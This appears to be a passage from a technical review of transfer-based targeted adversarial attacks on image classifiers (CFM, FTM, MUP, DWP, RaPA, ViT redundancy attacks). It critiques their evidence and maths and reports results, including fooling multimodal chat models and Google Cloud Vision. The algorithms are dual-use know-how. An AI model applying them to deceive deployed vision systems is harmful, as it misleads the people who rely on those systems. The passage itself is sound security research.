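Attack success depends on the total amount of mixing. With $\alpha_{max}$ at 0.75, raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the average success rate from 57.2% to 61.9%, but raising $p$ further to 0.15 lowered the rate to 58.9%. The strongest mixing tested ($p = 0.15$ and $\alpha_{max} = 1$) gave only 50.3%. Combining a smaller $p$ with a larger $\alpha_{max}$, or the reverse, came within about 1.5 percentage points of the best result.

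### Whether the surrogate still recognises clean images

If parameter redundancy explains why CFM works, the surrogate should still classify clean images well when other images' features are mixed in. Neither the paper nor the *Appendix for Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports the surrogate's accuracy under these conditions.

In *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) introduce Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM), which keeps CFM's mixing and settings and adds small learned perturbations to the feature maps. The paper's supplementary material (2025) gives the surrogate's clean accuracy (%) as $p$ increases.

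| Disturbance | $p$ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned perturbations and mixing | 51.9 | 28.3 | 14.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Learned perturbations only | 79.8 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 67.0 | 65.3 |

At $p = 0.1$, the setting that transfers best, the surrogate labels only 51.9% of clean images correctly. Mixing accounts for about 28 points of the lost accuracy. The total loss is unknown because Liang and colleagues do not give the undisturbed network's accuracy, and CFM without the learned perturbations would probably score somewhat higher. Even so, the effect is much larger than the drop of about 10% that Li and colleagues allowed when they set the strength of Ghost Networks.

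The claim that the disturbance leaves the surrogate's classifications largely unchanged is therefore wrong for this kind of mixing. Higher clean accuracy also doesn't mean better transfer. The surrogate is far more accurate with the learned perturbations alone, but Liang and colleagues call the clean features crucial to FTM's performance. Some accuracy seems necessary, because at $p = 1$, where accuracy is 3.8%, the attack almost never succeeds.

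Two things may explain why a surrogate that makes so many mistakes is still useful. Accuracy is measured on single random draws, while the attack sums gradients over 300 draws, so errors that differ between draws may partly cancel. A targeted attack also needs the surrogate to respond appropriately to features of the target class, which accuracy on the true label tests only indirectly.

### Feature Tuning Mixup: learning the disturbance

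Liang and colleagues object that CFM's clean features have nothing to do with the particular attack under way. A perturbation designed to obstruct that attack should make a tougher opponent. They therefore state the problem as a contest,

$$\min_{x^{adv}} \; \max_{\Delta z} \; J\big(x^{adv}, y^{*};\, \Delta z\big),$$

where $y^*$ is the target label and $\Delta z$ stands for perturbations added to the feature maps of the surrogate. The image changes to lower the loss for the target label, and the feature perturbations change to raise it. Qin and colleagues had set up a similar contest, but with both sides perturbing pixels, which takes many extra backward passes.

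FTM avoids that cost by improving the feature perturbations only a little at each step. Every eligible layer $k$ keeps its own perturbation $\Delta z_k$, which starts at zero. In the forward pass, the layer's feature map $z_k$ becomes

$$\bar z_k = z_k + \beta\,\|z_k\|\,\frac{\Delta z_k}{\|\Delta z_k\| + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction keeps only the direction of $\Delta z_k$, and β fixes its size relative to the feature map. With β = 0.01, the learned perturbation is 1% as large as the feature map it alters. Each layer then has a probability $p = 0.1$ of selection. A selected layer mixes $\bar z_k$ with a random clean feature map, exactly as in CFM, and the others pass $\bar z_k$ on as it is.

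A single backward pass gives the gradients for the image and for the perturbations of the selected layers. The attack updates the image as usual and adds the gradient for each selected $\Delta z_k$ to that perturbation to increase the loss. The other perturbations stay unchanged until their layers are next selected. Since each $\Delta z_k$ is a running sum of gradients and only its direction matters, it behaves much like the momentum term in MI-FGSM.

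The learned perturbation has to stay small. Success is stable for β below 0.02 and falls substantially above 0.04.

### What the learned perturbations add

Liang and colleagues repeated the CFM experiments on a faster graphics card. The table gives average targeted success rates (%), excluding the surrogate. FTM-E applies FTM independently to two copies of the surrogate at each step.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to nine convolutional networks | ResNet-50 to five transformers | Inception-v3 to nine convolutional networks | Inception-v3 to five transformers | Seconds per image (ResNet-50) |
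|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 72.0 | 21.8 | 32.9 | 8.9 | 1.39 |
| FTM | 75.1 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 11.5 | 1.54 |
| FTM-E | 77.4 | 29.8 | 46.2 | 15.3 | 2.92 |

FTM improves on CFM by three to five points in most of these comparisons and takes about 11% longer. Liang and colleagues emphasise FTM-E's 12-point lead over CFM from Inception-v3 when the average includes the surrogate. Most of that lead comes from FTM-E's second copy, since FTM with a single copy leads by only 3.2 points on the same measure. FTM-E also computes two gradients per step, while CFM computes one. In a fairer test with ResNet-50, they gave CFM extra copies too, and FTM with two copies still beat CFM with five.

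FTM's gain varies with the surrogate. With LeViT, which combines convolutional layers with a transformer, FTM raises the average over eleven targets from 38.2% to 52.8%, by far the largest improvement in the paper or its supplement. With a pure ViT as the surrogate, FTM raises the average over ten convolutional networks only from 17.4% to 18.5%, slightly less than ODI does.

Liang and colleagues also tested FTM-E examples made on ViT against four multimodal chat models released in 2024. They asked each model whether each of 100 images was a photo of the target class. The models answered yes for 27 (GPT-4o) to 47 (Qwen2-VL) of them. The supplement does not report how often the models answered yes for the unaltered images, and a yes-or-no question is an easier test for the attacker than asking what the image contains.

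When both attacks have more computation, FTM's lead over CFM largely disappears. Su and colleagues gave every attack 1,000 steps with five gradients per step. From ResNet-50, CFM averaged 37.0% and FTM 38.1% on the five transformers where Liang and colleagues had found FTM 4.9 points ahead. From DenseNet-121, their averages were within a point of each other. Su and colleagues were promoting a different attack and had no obvious reason to favour CFM over FTM. Averaging over many random disturbances may already provide most of what a learned one adds.

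## Random pruning: removing weights instead of perturbing features

Ghost Networks, DHF and CFM all alter activations. Other attacks prune the surrogate's weights while computing the adversarial example, which tests the redundancy argument more directly. If an example overfits its surrogate because of spare weights, deleting them should improve transfer, and the improvement should be larger for surrogates with more spare weights.

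### Masking the least important weights

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*, liken a surrogate to training data and propose cleaning that data. They cite a finding that VGG-16 loses almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 when half of the filters in its first layer are removed. They argue that if such weights do little for classification, an attack should not be allowed to overfit them.

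Masking Unimportant Parameters (MUP) scores each weight $\theta_i$ by how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. Testing the weights one at a time would take a forward pass for each, so MUP uses a first-order Taylor approximation:

$$V_i = \big|J(\theta) - J(\theta \text{ with } \theta_i = 0)\big| \approx \left|\theta_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

At each step, MUP scores the weights on the current image, masks those with the lowest scores, and computes the pixel gradient through the rest. It masks 15% of the weights in Inception-v3, 25% in DenseNet-121 and 30% in Inception-v4. Scoring all the weights takes a single backward pass, which doubles the number of backward passes with MI-FGSM.

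At ε = 16, MUP raised MI-FGSM's success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 from 54.1% to 66.2%. Ghost Networks reached 61.6% with half as many backward passes. From DenseNet-121 to Inception-v4, MUP raised the rate from 61.4% to 76.0%.

Yang and colleagues also tried masking the same shares of weights but choosing those with the smallest absolute values, which engineers normally regard as redundant. This did not improve transfer. They attribute this to the fact that the ranking does not depend on the image. The mask also stays the same at every step, so the attack uses one fixed network, whereas MUP's mask changes as the image changes. The comparison is not quite even, because they had chosen the masking shares for MUP's score.

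*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. The surrogate was a copy of Pythia-1.4B, a small model, with its less important neurons pruned. Moderate pruning sometimes improved transfer over the full model, for example on a spam-detection dataset, but heavy pruning weakened it substantially.

### Deleting a random half of the small weights

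Diversified Weight Pruning (DWP), by Wang, Wu and Chen, also targets small weights but adds randomness. It marks the 70% of weights with the smallest absolute values as prunable, and at each step deletes each of them with probability 0.5:

$$\theta' = (1 - m \odot b)\odot\theta, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a prunable weight and 0 otherwise. Each step therefore runs without about 35% of the network's weights, but never without any of the largest 30%. As in Ghost Networks, the draw changes from step to step.

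The table gives targeted success rates (%) from a single surrogate, averaged over three other convolutional networks, with ε = 16 and 100 steps. The baseline combines look-ahead momentum, scaled copies, gradient smoothing and random resizing.

| Surrogate | Baseline | With Ghost Networks | With DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.7 | 39.2 | 45.5 |
| VGG-16 | 21.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 |
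| Inception-v3 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 13.2 |

DWP improves transfer by deleting small weights, but Yang and colleagues found no benefit from deleting them. The experiments differ in several ways (Yang and colleagues used untargeted attacks, for instance), but the most likely reason for the different results is that DWP keeps changing which weights it deletes, just as Ghost Networks benefits from switching between ghost networks.

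Wang, Wu and Chen also measured how much pruning each surrogate tolerates. VGG-16 stayed accurate with up to 80% of its connections removed, while the other three networks lost nearly all their accuracy at that level. They argue that DWP hardly beats Ghost Networks on VGG-16 because protecting the important weights helps little when a network has so many spare ones.

But the same measurement fits poorly with the claim that redundancy drives the gain. VGG-16 is the most redundant of the four networks, yet it gains the fewest percentage points from DWP over the baseline (6.2, compared with 19.8 for DenseNet-121). ResNet-50 gains even less relative to its baseline, and four networks of such different designs cannot establish a trend. Redundancy, which makes pruning safe, may also make pruning less useful, because deleting weights that hardly matter also hardly changes the gradient and so leaves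 the pruned copies too alike. This is a plausible reason for VGG-16's small gain.

Wang, Wu and Chen compared perturbations from pruned copies of the same network to show that the copies differ. Perturbations from two copies were nearly orthogonal, almost as close to orthogonal as those from two different networks. The test used only ten images, and near-orthogonality may be weak evidence here, because adversarial examples transfer between different networks even though those networks' perturbations are also nearly orthogonal.

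DWP's benefit also depends on which attack it is added to. When three surrogates were attacked together, DWP added 16.6 points to gradient smoothing, 18.9 to look-ahead momentum and 18.5 to scaled copies, but only 2.9 to random resizing. Resizing was by far the strongest of the four without DWP, and with several surrogates it seems to already supply most of the variety that pruning would add.

Against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, the combined attack succeeded on 27 of 100 images. Ghost Networks raised this to 43, and DWP raised it to 50.

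### RaPA: masks on any weight

The Random Parameter Pruning Attack (RaPA) is an attack, not a defence. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) first presented it in *A Simple DropConnect Approach to Transfer-based Targeted Attack* under a different name, taken from DropConnect, a training technique that randomly drops weights. They renamed it for the version at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference.

RaPA masks the parameters of fully connected (linear) layers and normalisation layers. A normalisation layer standardises each channel of a feature map, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. At each of *T* steps, the attack does the following:

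1. It draws a new random mask for every selected layer, in which each entry is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, and multiplies the layer's weights and biases, or scales and shifts, by the mask.
2. It randomly resizes the current image and computes the gradient through the masked network.
3. It repeats the first two operations until it has $S$ gradients, and averages them.
4. It updates the image with momentum and clips the result to the budget.

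Su and colleagues use $T$ = 1,000 and $S$ = 5 in the main experiments, so each example takes 5,000 gradients. The masks are sparse, with $p$ = 0.05 for ResNet-50, 0.04 for DenseNet-121, 0.02 for Inception-v3 and 0.01 for ViT. RaPA does not rescale the remaining parameters.

#### What the masks remove in a ResNet

The choice of which layers to mask affects what RaPA can show about redundancy. Su and colleagues masked different layers of ResNet-50 and averaged targeted attack success over 16 models, including ResNet-50 itself.

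| Layers masked in ResNet-50 | Mean success (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random resizing only) | 42.0 |
| Fully connected | 41.1 |
| Convolutional | 65.1 |
| Normalisation | 72.1 |
| Normalisation and fully connected (RaPA) | 72.4 |
| All three | 69.2 |

Nearly all of RaPA's gain on this surrogate comes from the normalisation layers. ResNet-50 has about 53,000 scales and shifts among its 25.6 million parameters. Masking 5% of these scales and shifts removes around 2,700, or roughly one in ten thousand of the network's parameters. The network can almost certainly spare that many, but removing them has wide effects because setting a scale to zero replaces a channel's whole grid of activations with a constant. On a ResNet, RaPA therefore works much like dropout applied to entire channels, which makes it similar to the feature-level attacks even though it prunes parameters.

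The convolutional row is a better test of weight removal, since convolutions hold most of ResNet-50's weights. Masking 5% of the convolutional weights raises attack success by 23 points, so removing random weights helps, though less than disturbing whole channels. Su and colleagues suspect that attacks depend less on individual convolutional weights. In ViT, most of the weights are in fully connected layers, and masking these alone (63.9%) works better than masking the normalisation layers alone (58.6%).

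### Transfer from convolutional networks

The main experiments used the ImageNet-Compatible images with ε = 16. The table shows mean targeted success rates (%). The "transformers" columns cover five vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The "convolutional" columns cover nine networks and exclude the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to transformers | DenseNet-121 to transformers | ResNet-50 to convolutional | DenseNet-121 to convolutional | Inception-v3 to convolutional |
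|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing (RDI) | 9.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 33.8 | 9.3 |
| DWP | 12.1 | 9.2 | – | – | 28.0 |
| MUP | 20.7 | 16.1 | 77.2 | 66.4 | 21.8 |
| CFM | 32.2 | 22.3 | 85.3 | 73.0 | 50.1 |
| FTM | 33.3 | 22.8 | – | – | – |
| RaPA | 45.0 | 40.3 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 64.7 |

For transfer from ResNet-50 to the transformers, RaPA's success rate is 45.0%, 11.7 points above the 33.3% of FTM, the best earlier attack. With DenseNet-121 as the source model, the lead is 17.5 points. The lead is much smaller where earlier attacks already do well, such as in transfer from ResNet-50 to other convolutional networks. In untargeted attacks, RaPA does about as well as CFM, which averages 98.2%.

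Protecting important weights does not seem to help. RaPA masks important and unimportant parameters alike, and it beats both MUP and DWP by a wide margin. However, RaPA disturbs different layers, and DWP may have used a weaker base attack, since Su and colleagues list MUP but not DWP among the attacks they combined with RDI.

RaPA's lead also depends on the masking probability. RaPA averaged 66.3% on the 16 models over the values of $p$ that Su and colleagues tried on ResNet-50, from 0.01 to 0.09. CFM averaged 66.1% on the same models. RaPA was more than two points ahead of its competitors only for $p$ between 0.03 and 0.07.

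### Do adversarial examples rely on a few weights?

Su and colleagues say that earlier attacks transfer badly because their examples rely too much on a small set of the surrogate's parameters. Their evidence is a pilot study on ResNet-50. For each finished adversarial example, they scored every parameter by its importance to the attack,

$$I(\theta_i) = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2,$$

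where $L$ is the attack's loss on that example. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the parameter were removed. Second derivatives are expensive, so they used the square of $\theta_i\,\partial L/\partial\theta_i$ instead, which is MUP's score squared. They then removed the 0.5% of parameters with the highest scores, in groups that depend on one another, and checked whether the example still fooled the network.

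Before any parameters were removed, every attack fooled ResNet-50 at least 98% of the time. Removing the *least* important 0.5% of parameters changed no result by more than 0.2 points. The table shows the results of removing the most important 0.5%, along with the Gini coefficient of the importance scores and the transfer rates from ResNet-50 to the transformers and CLIP. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly importance is distributed, from 0 when it is perfectly even to near 1 when a few parameters have nearly all of it. Block Shuffle and Rotate (BSR) cuts the image into blocks and rearranges them at each step.

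| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 after removal (%) | Gini coefficient | Transfer to transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 16.0 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| RDI | 28.6 | 0.30 | 9.2 |
| Admix | 29.9 | 0.12 | 17.1 |
| BSR | 36.7 | 0.25 | 17.7 |
| Scaled copies | 31.9 | 0.21 | 18.4 |
| ODI | 19.9 | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| CFM | 51.3 | 0.19 | 32.2 |
| RaPA | 64.5 | 0.08 | 45.0 |

#### Damage to the network

The study does not control for damage to the network. Su and colleagues give no clean accuracy for ResNet-50 after the removal, and they did not remove a random 0.5% of parameters for comparison. The least important 0.5% is a poor control, because removing parameters that score as unimportant should change nothing. Removing the parameters to which the network's output is most sensitive may leave it unable to recognise the target class at all. A targeted attack would then fail however many parameters it relied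 on.

General damage less easily explains why some attacks survive the removal much better than others. But RaPA's examples are made on networks with missing parameters, so they would be expected to tolerate missing parameters better than other examples do. An example that raises the target class's score by a wide margin would also survive more damage than one that barely succeeds.

A supplementary experiment tests the explanation more directly. If reliance on a few parameters prevents transfer, masking those parameters during the attack should improve it. Su and colleagues masked the most important 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of ResNet-50's parameters, and mean success on the 16 models was 0.2%, 27.7%, 36.7% and 38.9% respectively, compared with 42.0% without masking. They attribute the collapse at 1% to damage to the surrogate, which supports the worry about the pilot study, where they removed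 half as many parameters. They consider masking the smallest share harmless. None of the four shares improved transfer, even those small enough to leave the network largely intact.

#### How much the Gini coefficients show

RaPA has the lowest Gini coefficient and the best transfer, but among the other attacks, a lower coefficient does not consistently go with better transfer. Importance is more evenly spread for Admix (0.12) than for CFM (0.19), though CFM transfers almost twice as well. ODI has the least even distribution and ranks third for transfer. Across the eight attacks, the rank correlation between evenness and transfer is about 0.5, which is weak evidence from so few cases.

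The Gini coefficients are also hard to interpret because Su and colleagues computed them on the exponential of each importance score, to make the differences clearer. An ordinary Gini coefficient stays the same if every value shrinks by the same factor, but theirs does not. For two parameters with importances of 1 and 3, the ordinary coefficient is 0.25 and theirs is 0.38. If both importances are a hundred times smaller, the ordinary coefficient is still 0.25, but theirs drops to 0.005. A low coefficient can therefore mean either that importance is evenly spread or that it is small everywhere. Small importances may explain why the coefficients for convolutional layers, where each weight contributes little, are 0.12 or lower for every attack.

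### The expansion over random masks

Su and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that random masking evens out importance. Let $M$ be the random mask. They expand the loss to second order around the unmasked parameters, average over masks, and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[L(M\odot\theta)\big] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2.$$

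The sum on the right is the total importance. They conclude that minimising the average loss also penalises importance, which forces the example to spread its reliance over all the parameters.

The expansion leaves out a term. A mask entry has a mean of $1-p$, so masking changes $\theta_i$ by $-p\,\theta_i$ on average, and the expected loss also contains

$$-p\sum_i \theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

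Su and colleagues set this average change to zero because $p$ is small. But for small $p$, the penalty they keep is also proportional to $p$. Both terms shrink at the same rate as $p$ decreases, so a small $p$ doesn't justify dropping only the average change.

Their formula can be repaired by expanding around the average masked network, whose parameters are $(1-p)\theta$. The first-order term then vanishes exactly, and $p(1-p)\theta_i^2$ is the correct variance:

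$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[L(M\odot\theta)\big] \approx L\big((1-p)\theta\big) + \frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i^2}\bigg|_{(1-p)\theta}\theta_i^2.$$

In this form, masking shrinks all the masked parameters by a fraction $p$ and adds the penalty. A shrinkage of 5% is small in one layer, but ResNet-50 has 53 normalisation layers and the shrinkage can build up from one to the next. One could rescale the surviving parameters, as Ghost Networks does with activations, or attack a uniformly shrunken network without any masks. Either test would show how much of the gain depends on the shrinkage and how much on the penalty.

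Even with the correction, the penalty does not make importance more equal, because it depends only on the sum. One parameter with an importance of 10 and nine with none have the same sum as ten parameters with an importance of 1 each. Minimising the penalty lowers this total, and because second derivatives can be negative, the attack could also do so without distributing importance more equally. This fits the problem with the Gini coefficients, which fall when total importance falls, even if its distribution stays just as unequal.

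The expansion does support the claim that RaPA favours examples whose loss changes little when the surrogate's parameters change. The target model has entirely different parameters, so an example that still fools the surrogate after many small random changes to its parameters may be more likely to fool the target too. This explanation requires the surrogate to keep working under the masks, but it does not require most of its weights to be superfluous.

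In the first version of the paper, Su and colleagues explained the same algorithm differently, arguing that the *pixels* of a perturbation depend too much on one another. When they randomly erased pixels from finished perturbations made with DIM, ODI or CFM, the success rate fell clearly once more than 20% were gone. Masking pixels during the attack improved on random resizing but did not consistently match the best attacks. The success rates are better supported than either explanation of the algorithm.

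### Variety and the size of the surrogate

Su and colleagues also treat RaPA as a way of getting many surrogates from one. As they raised $p$ on ResNet-50, the masked copies' outputs differed more and their accuracy fell. Transfer peaked at $p$ = 0.05, which they regard as the best compromise between variety and accuracy.

RaPA adds less when the attacker already has several different networks, as we would expect if it mainly supplies variety. With ResNet-50 alone as the surrogate, RaPA beats CFM by 12.8 points on the transformers and CLIP. With five different convolutional networks as surrogates, the lead shrinks to 2.6 points, with RaPA at 63.3% and CFM at 60.7%. Both attacks do much better with five real networks than with random variants of one, with CFM gaining 28.5 points and RaPA 18.3.

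Larger surrogates offer another check on redundancy. ConvNeXtV2-L, a convolutional network with 198 million parameters, has nearly eight times as many as ResNet-50. From this surrogate, RaPA averages 56.7% on transformers, somewhat better than from ResNet-50, but only 46.4% on convolutional networks, where ResNet-50 gives 88.0%. DINOv2-L, a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, gives 49.3% on transformers and 41.4% on convolutional networks. RaPA beats CFM by more than 20 points in all four cases, so random masking remains useful on large networks, but the extra parameters do not consistently improve transfer.

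## Vision transformers: redundancy in attention, tokens and feed-forward layers

Nearly all the surrogates discussed so far were convolutional networks. In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the redundancy argument to vision transformers (ViTs). They argue that a transformer does more computation than it needs to classify an image, and that an attacker can use the surplus to make adversarial examples transfer better. This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues behind P2FA, and two of its members also wrote the DHF paper.

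### Tokens, heads and feed-forward layers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, the usual surrogate, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches and adds one more token, the class token. The tokens pass through twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The model then predicts the label from the class token's final value.

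The attention layer lets tokens exchange information. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token. With these stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head's output is

$$Z = A V, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of each key. The softmax makes every row of the attention map $A$ positive and sum to 1, so $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$'s value in what token $i$ receives. Papers call these shares "attention weights", but they are activations, which the network computes afresh for each image, and not parameters.

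The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It expands the token into a larger set of hidden units, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back to the original size. Skip connections carry the tokens past both the attention and feed-forward layers, as in a ResNet.

### What the network can do without

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Data-level redundancy arises because many image patches show similar content, so their tokens carry similar information. Engineers already speed up transformers by discarding or merging some of these tokens. Model-level redundancy comes from over-parameterisation and from training methods that randomly switch off hidden units or whole blocks. Attention heads also contribute unequally, and many attend to similar regions.

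In an appendix, they removed random parts of a ViT and measured its accuracy on clean ImageNet images. To test data-level redundancy, they dropped patch tokens before the first block or set attention weights to zero, but always kept the class token. They describe accuracy as remarkably stable with up to half of the tokens or attention weights removed. To test model-level redundancy, they disabled attention heads or dropped hidden units in the feed-forward layers. Accuracy declined gradually and was still high with 30% to 50% of either removed. They conclude that ViTs are significantly over-parameterised.

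Only the tests on heads and hidden units support that conclusion, because a network with no spare parameters could still recognise a photograph with half its patches missing if the rest showed enough of the object. Skip connections may also explain some of the tolerance for missing heads, as they may for masked activations in ResNet-101. Each test removed one kind of part, whereas the final attack combines several disturbances.

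### Disturbing the attention maps

Liu and colleagues first studied each operation separately by adding it to MI-FGSM. They used ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, with ε = 16 and ten steps, and attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images. The targets were four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and three transformer-based ones (PiT, Visformer and Swin).

One operation drops random attention weights. A new random mask $M$, with a share $r$ of its entries equal to 0 and the rest equal to 1, multiplies the scores before the softmax:

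$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} \odot M\right) V.$$

The attack's success on the surrogate stayed high as $r$ rose from 0.1 to 0.4, then fell at higher values. Success on the other models rose and then fell as $r$ increased, and the best value of $r$ depended on the target. Liu and colleagues conclude that moderate dropping concentrates the attack on fewer, more transferable features.

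As printed, however, the formula sets masked scores to zero before the softmax, which leaves those tokens in the sum. For example, if a token's scores for three others are 2, 0 and −2, its attention weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Masking the first score lowers its weight only to 0.47, and masking the third raises its weight to 0.11. To remove a token, the attacker would have to set its score to minus infinity or apply the mask after the softmax. If the code follows the formula, the operation spreads attention more evenly instead of making it sparser, and the gain needs a different explanation.

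They also take the high attack success on the surrogate as a sign of redundancy. But this success shows that gradients from the disturbed ViT still produce adversarial examples that fool the intact one, not that the disturbed ViT classifies correctly.

Another operation permutes the attention maps among the heads of a layer while the values stay in place. With π a random permutation, redrawn at each step, head $h$ computes

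$$Z_h = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\pi(h)}K_{\pi(h)}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_h.$$

The attack selects each layer with probability $p$ and permutes a share $r$ of its heads. Larger values of both generally improved transfer, but too much permutation, such as permuting every head in half of the layers, made it worse. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that different heads attend to similar regions. Similarity would explain why the surrogate tolerates the permutation, but the gain also depends on differences between the heads, because permuting identical attention maps would change nothing and the attack would be plain MI-FGSM.

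### Clean tokens and feed-forward copies

DHF improved transfer by mixing in clean features. The transformer version appends some tokens from the clean image to the adversarial ones at every block, so each adversarial token can also attend to clean tokens. The network's attention scores determine how much it takes from them. If all scores were equal, adding 30% as many clean tokens as adversarial ones would give the clean tokens $0.3/1.3$, or about 23%, of the attention.

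Clean tokens raised success on most targets and worked best when their number was about 30% to 50% of the original. Above roughly 40%, the gains levelled off or reversed slightly.

DHF's mixing has no effect on a clean image, and adding tokens here has almost none. If the added tokens come from the same block of the clean pass, they duplicate tokens already present, so they only double those tokens' weight relative to the others. Duplicating every token would leave the output unchanged. The surrogate therefore needs few spare parameters to tolerate the mixing, as in DHF.

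The feed-forward operation depends more directly on the parameters, because dropping a hidden unit has the same effect as deleting the weights that lead into and out of it. Instead of running the feed-forward layer once, the attack averages $q$ dropout copies of it:

$$\text{FFN}^{*}(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{e=1}^{q} \text{FFN}_{\theta_e}(z), \qquad q \sim U(1, E),$$

where $\theta_e$ denotes the layer's weights under the $e$-th random mask. Liu and colleagues call this a "ghost mixture of experts". The copies resemble the dropout variants in Ghost Networks, but the attack averages them inside each block instead of running several whole networks.

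They tried up to five copies and dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5. A rate of 0.3 was best for every $E$, and raising $E$ always helped. They attribute the gain from raising $E$ to diversity among the copies, but averaging also makes each pass less random. The last step of the layer is linear, so averaging the copies is the same as multiplying each hidden unit by the share of copies that kept it. At a rate of 0.3, a single copy loses a given unit 30% of the time, but three copies all lose it only 2.7% of the time. The advantage of more copies may therefore come from a milder disturbance and a less noisy gradient.

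### Making the surrogate more robust first

One further step has nothing to do with redundancy. Citing earlier work by Bose and colleagues, Liu and colleagues note that examples transfer better from a surrogate that is itself hard to fool. CFM's results with a perturbation-trained ResNet-50 point the same way. Retraining a whole ViT like this is expensive, so they append a set of trainable tokens $z_r$ to the image's own and train only those:

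$$\min_{z_r}\; \max_{\delta}\; J\big(x + \delta,\, y;\; z_r\big).$$

In each training round, the attacker makes an adversarial perturbation δ and then adjusts the tokens to lower the loss that δ causes. The actual attack begins after this training. The tokens add parameters to the surrogate, whereas the redundancy argument concerns parameters that the surrogate can do without.

The tokens can be trained separately for each image or once on a small set of images and then shared. The table gives average success rates (%), compared with 54.1% for plain MI-FGSM. All these averages include the surrogate.

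| Number of robust tokens | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for each image | 52.9 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| Shared by all images | 28.5 | 21.9 | 22.1 | 27.0 | 50.6 | 66.4 | 69.8 |

Adding 400 tokens gains about 14 to 16 points but triples the number of tokens and makes each attention map about nine times as large. This conflicts with the stated aim of redirecting the transformer's surplus computation without increasing the total. Small sets of shared tokens reduce success by around half or more.

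### Choosing operations for each block

The full attack learns which operations to use in each block. It keeps a matrix $P$ in which $P_{l,o}$ is the probability of choosing operation $o$ at block $l$. At every step it draws a few operations per block, runs the disturbed surrogate and shifts the probabilities towards choices that led to a high loss. The update uses REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from random choices, which estimates the gradient for each entry as

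$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, J(x+\delta,\, y)\cdot \frac{\mathbb{1}[\text{block } l \text{ used operation } o]}{P_{l,o}} \,\right].$$

The policy's reward is the surrogate's loss, because an attacker without access to the target cannot compute the target's loss. A high loss on the surrogate does not guarantee transfer, as I-FGSM shows. REINFORCE estimates are also noisy, and ten attack steps are few for learning a separate preference for each of twelve blocks. Liu and colleagues do not compare the learned policy with choosing operations uniformly at random, so the variety of operations alone could account for its success.

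### Comparison with other attacks

The final comparison covers three surrogates and nine competing attacks, some of them designed for transformers. Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) removes extreme values from the gradient as it passes back through the transformer. Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) alters the attention maps and token values in the forward pass. Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN) leaves the surrogate unchanged and searches for perturbations around which the loss is high and flat. The table gives success rates (%) averaged over the seven models other than the surrogate. No implementation of TGR or FPR was available for Swin.

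| Attack | From ViT-B/16 | From PiT-B | From Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 47.9 | 44.6 | 34.4 |
| FPR | 61.1 | 65.4 | – |
| TGR | 64.2 | 66.3 | – |
| PGN | 74.9 | 75.1 | 83.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 85.0 | 87.4 | 88.9 |

Liu and colleagues' attack ranks first with every surrogate. PGN, which does not alter the surrogate, achieves more than 70% of that attack's improvement over MI-FGSM with ViT-B/16 and PiT-B, and about 90% with Swin-T. An attacker can therefore obtain most of the gain without relying on spare parameters. Some of the gain may also come from the robust tokens. With ViT-B/16, counting the surrogate among the targets, the complete attack gains 32.8 points over MI-FGSM, and 400 robust tokens trained for each image gain 14.2 points on their own. The comparison with PGN does not separate the tokens' contribution from that of the redundancy operations.

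The group also tested adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 against four vision-language models (LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL and DeepSeek), which had to choose each image's label from 1,000 names. The attack beat PGN by 2.2 points on average, mostly because of a 5.5-point lead over the runner-up on Qwen.

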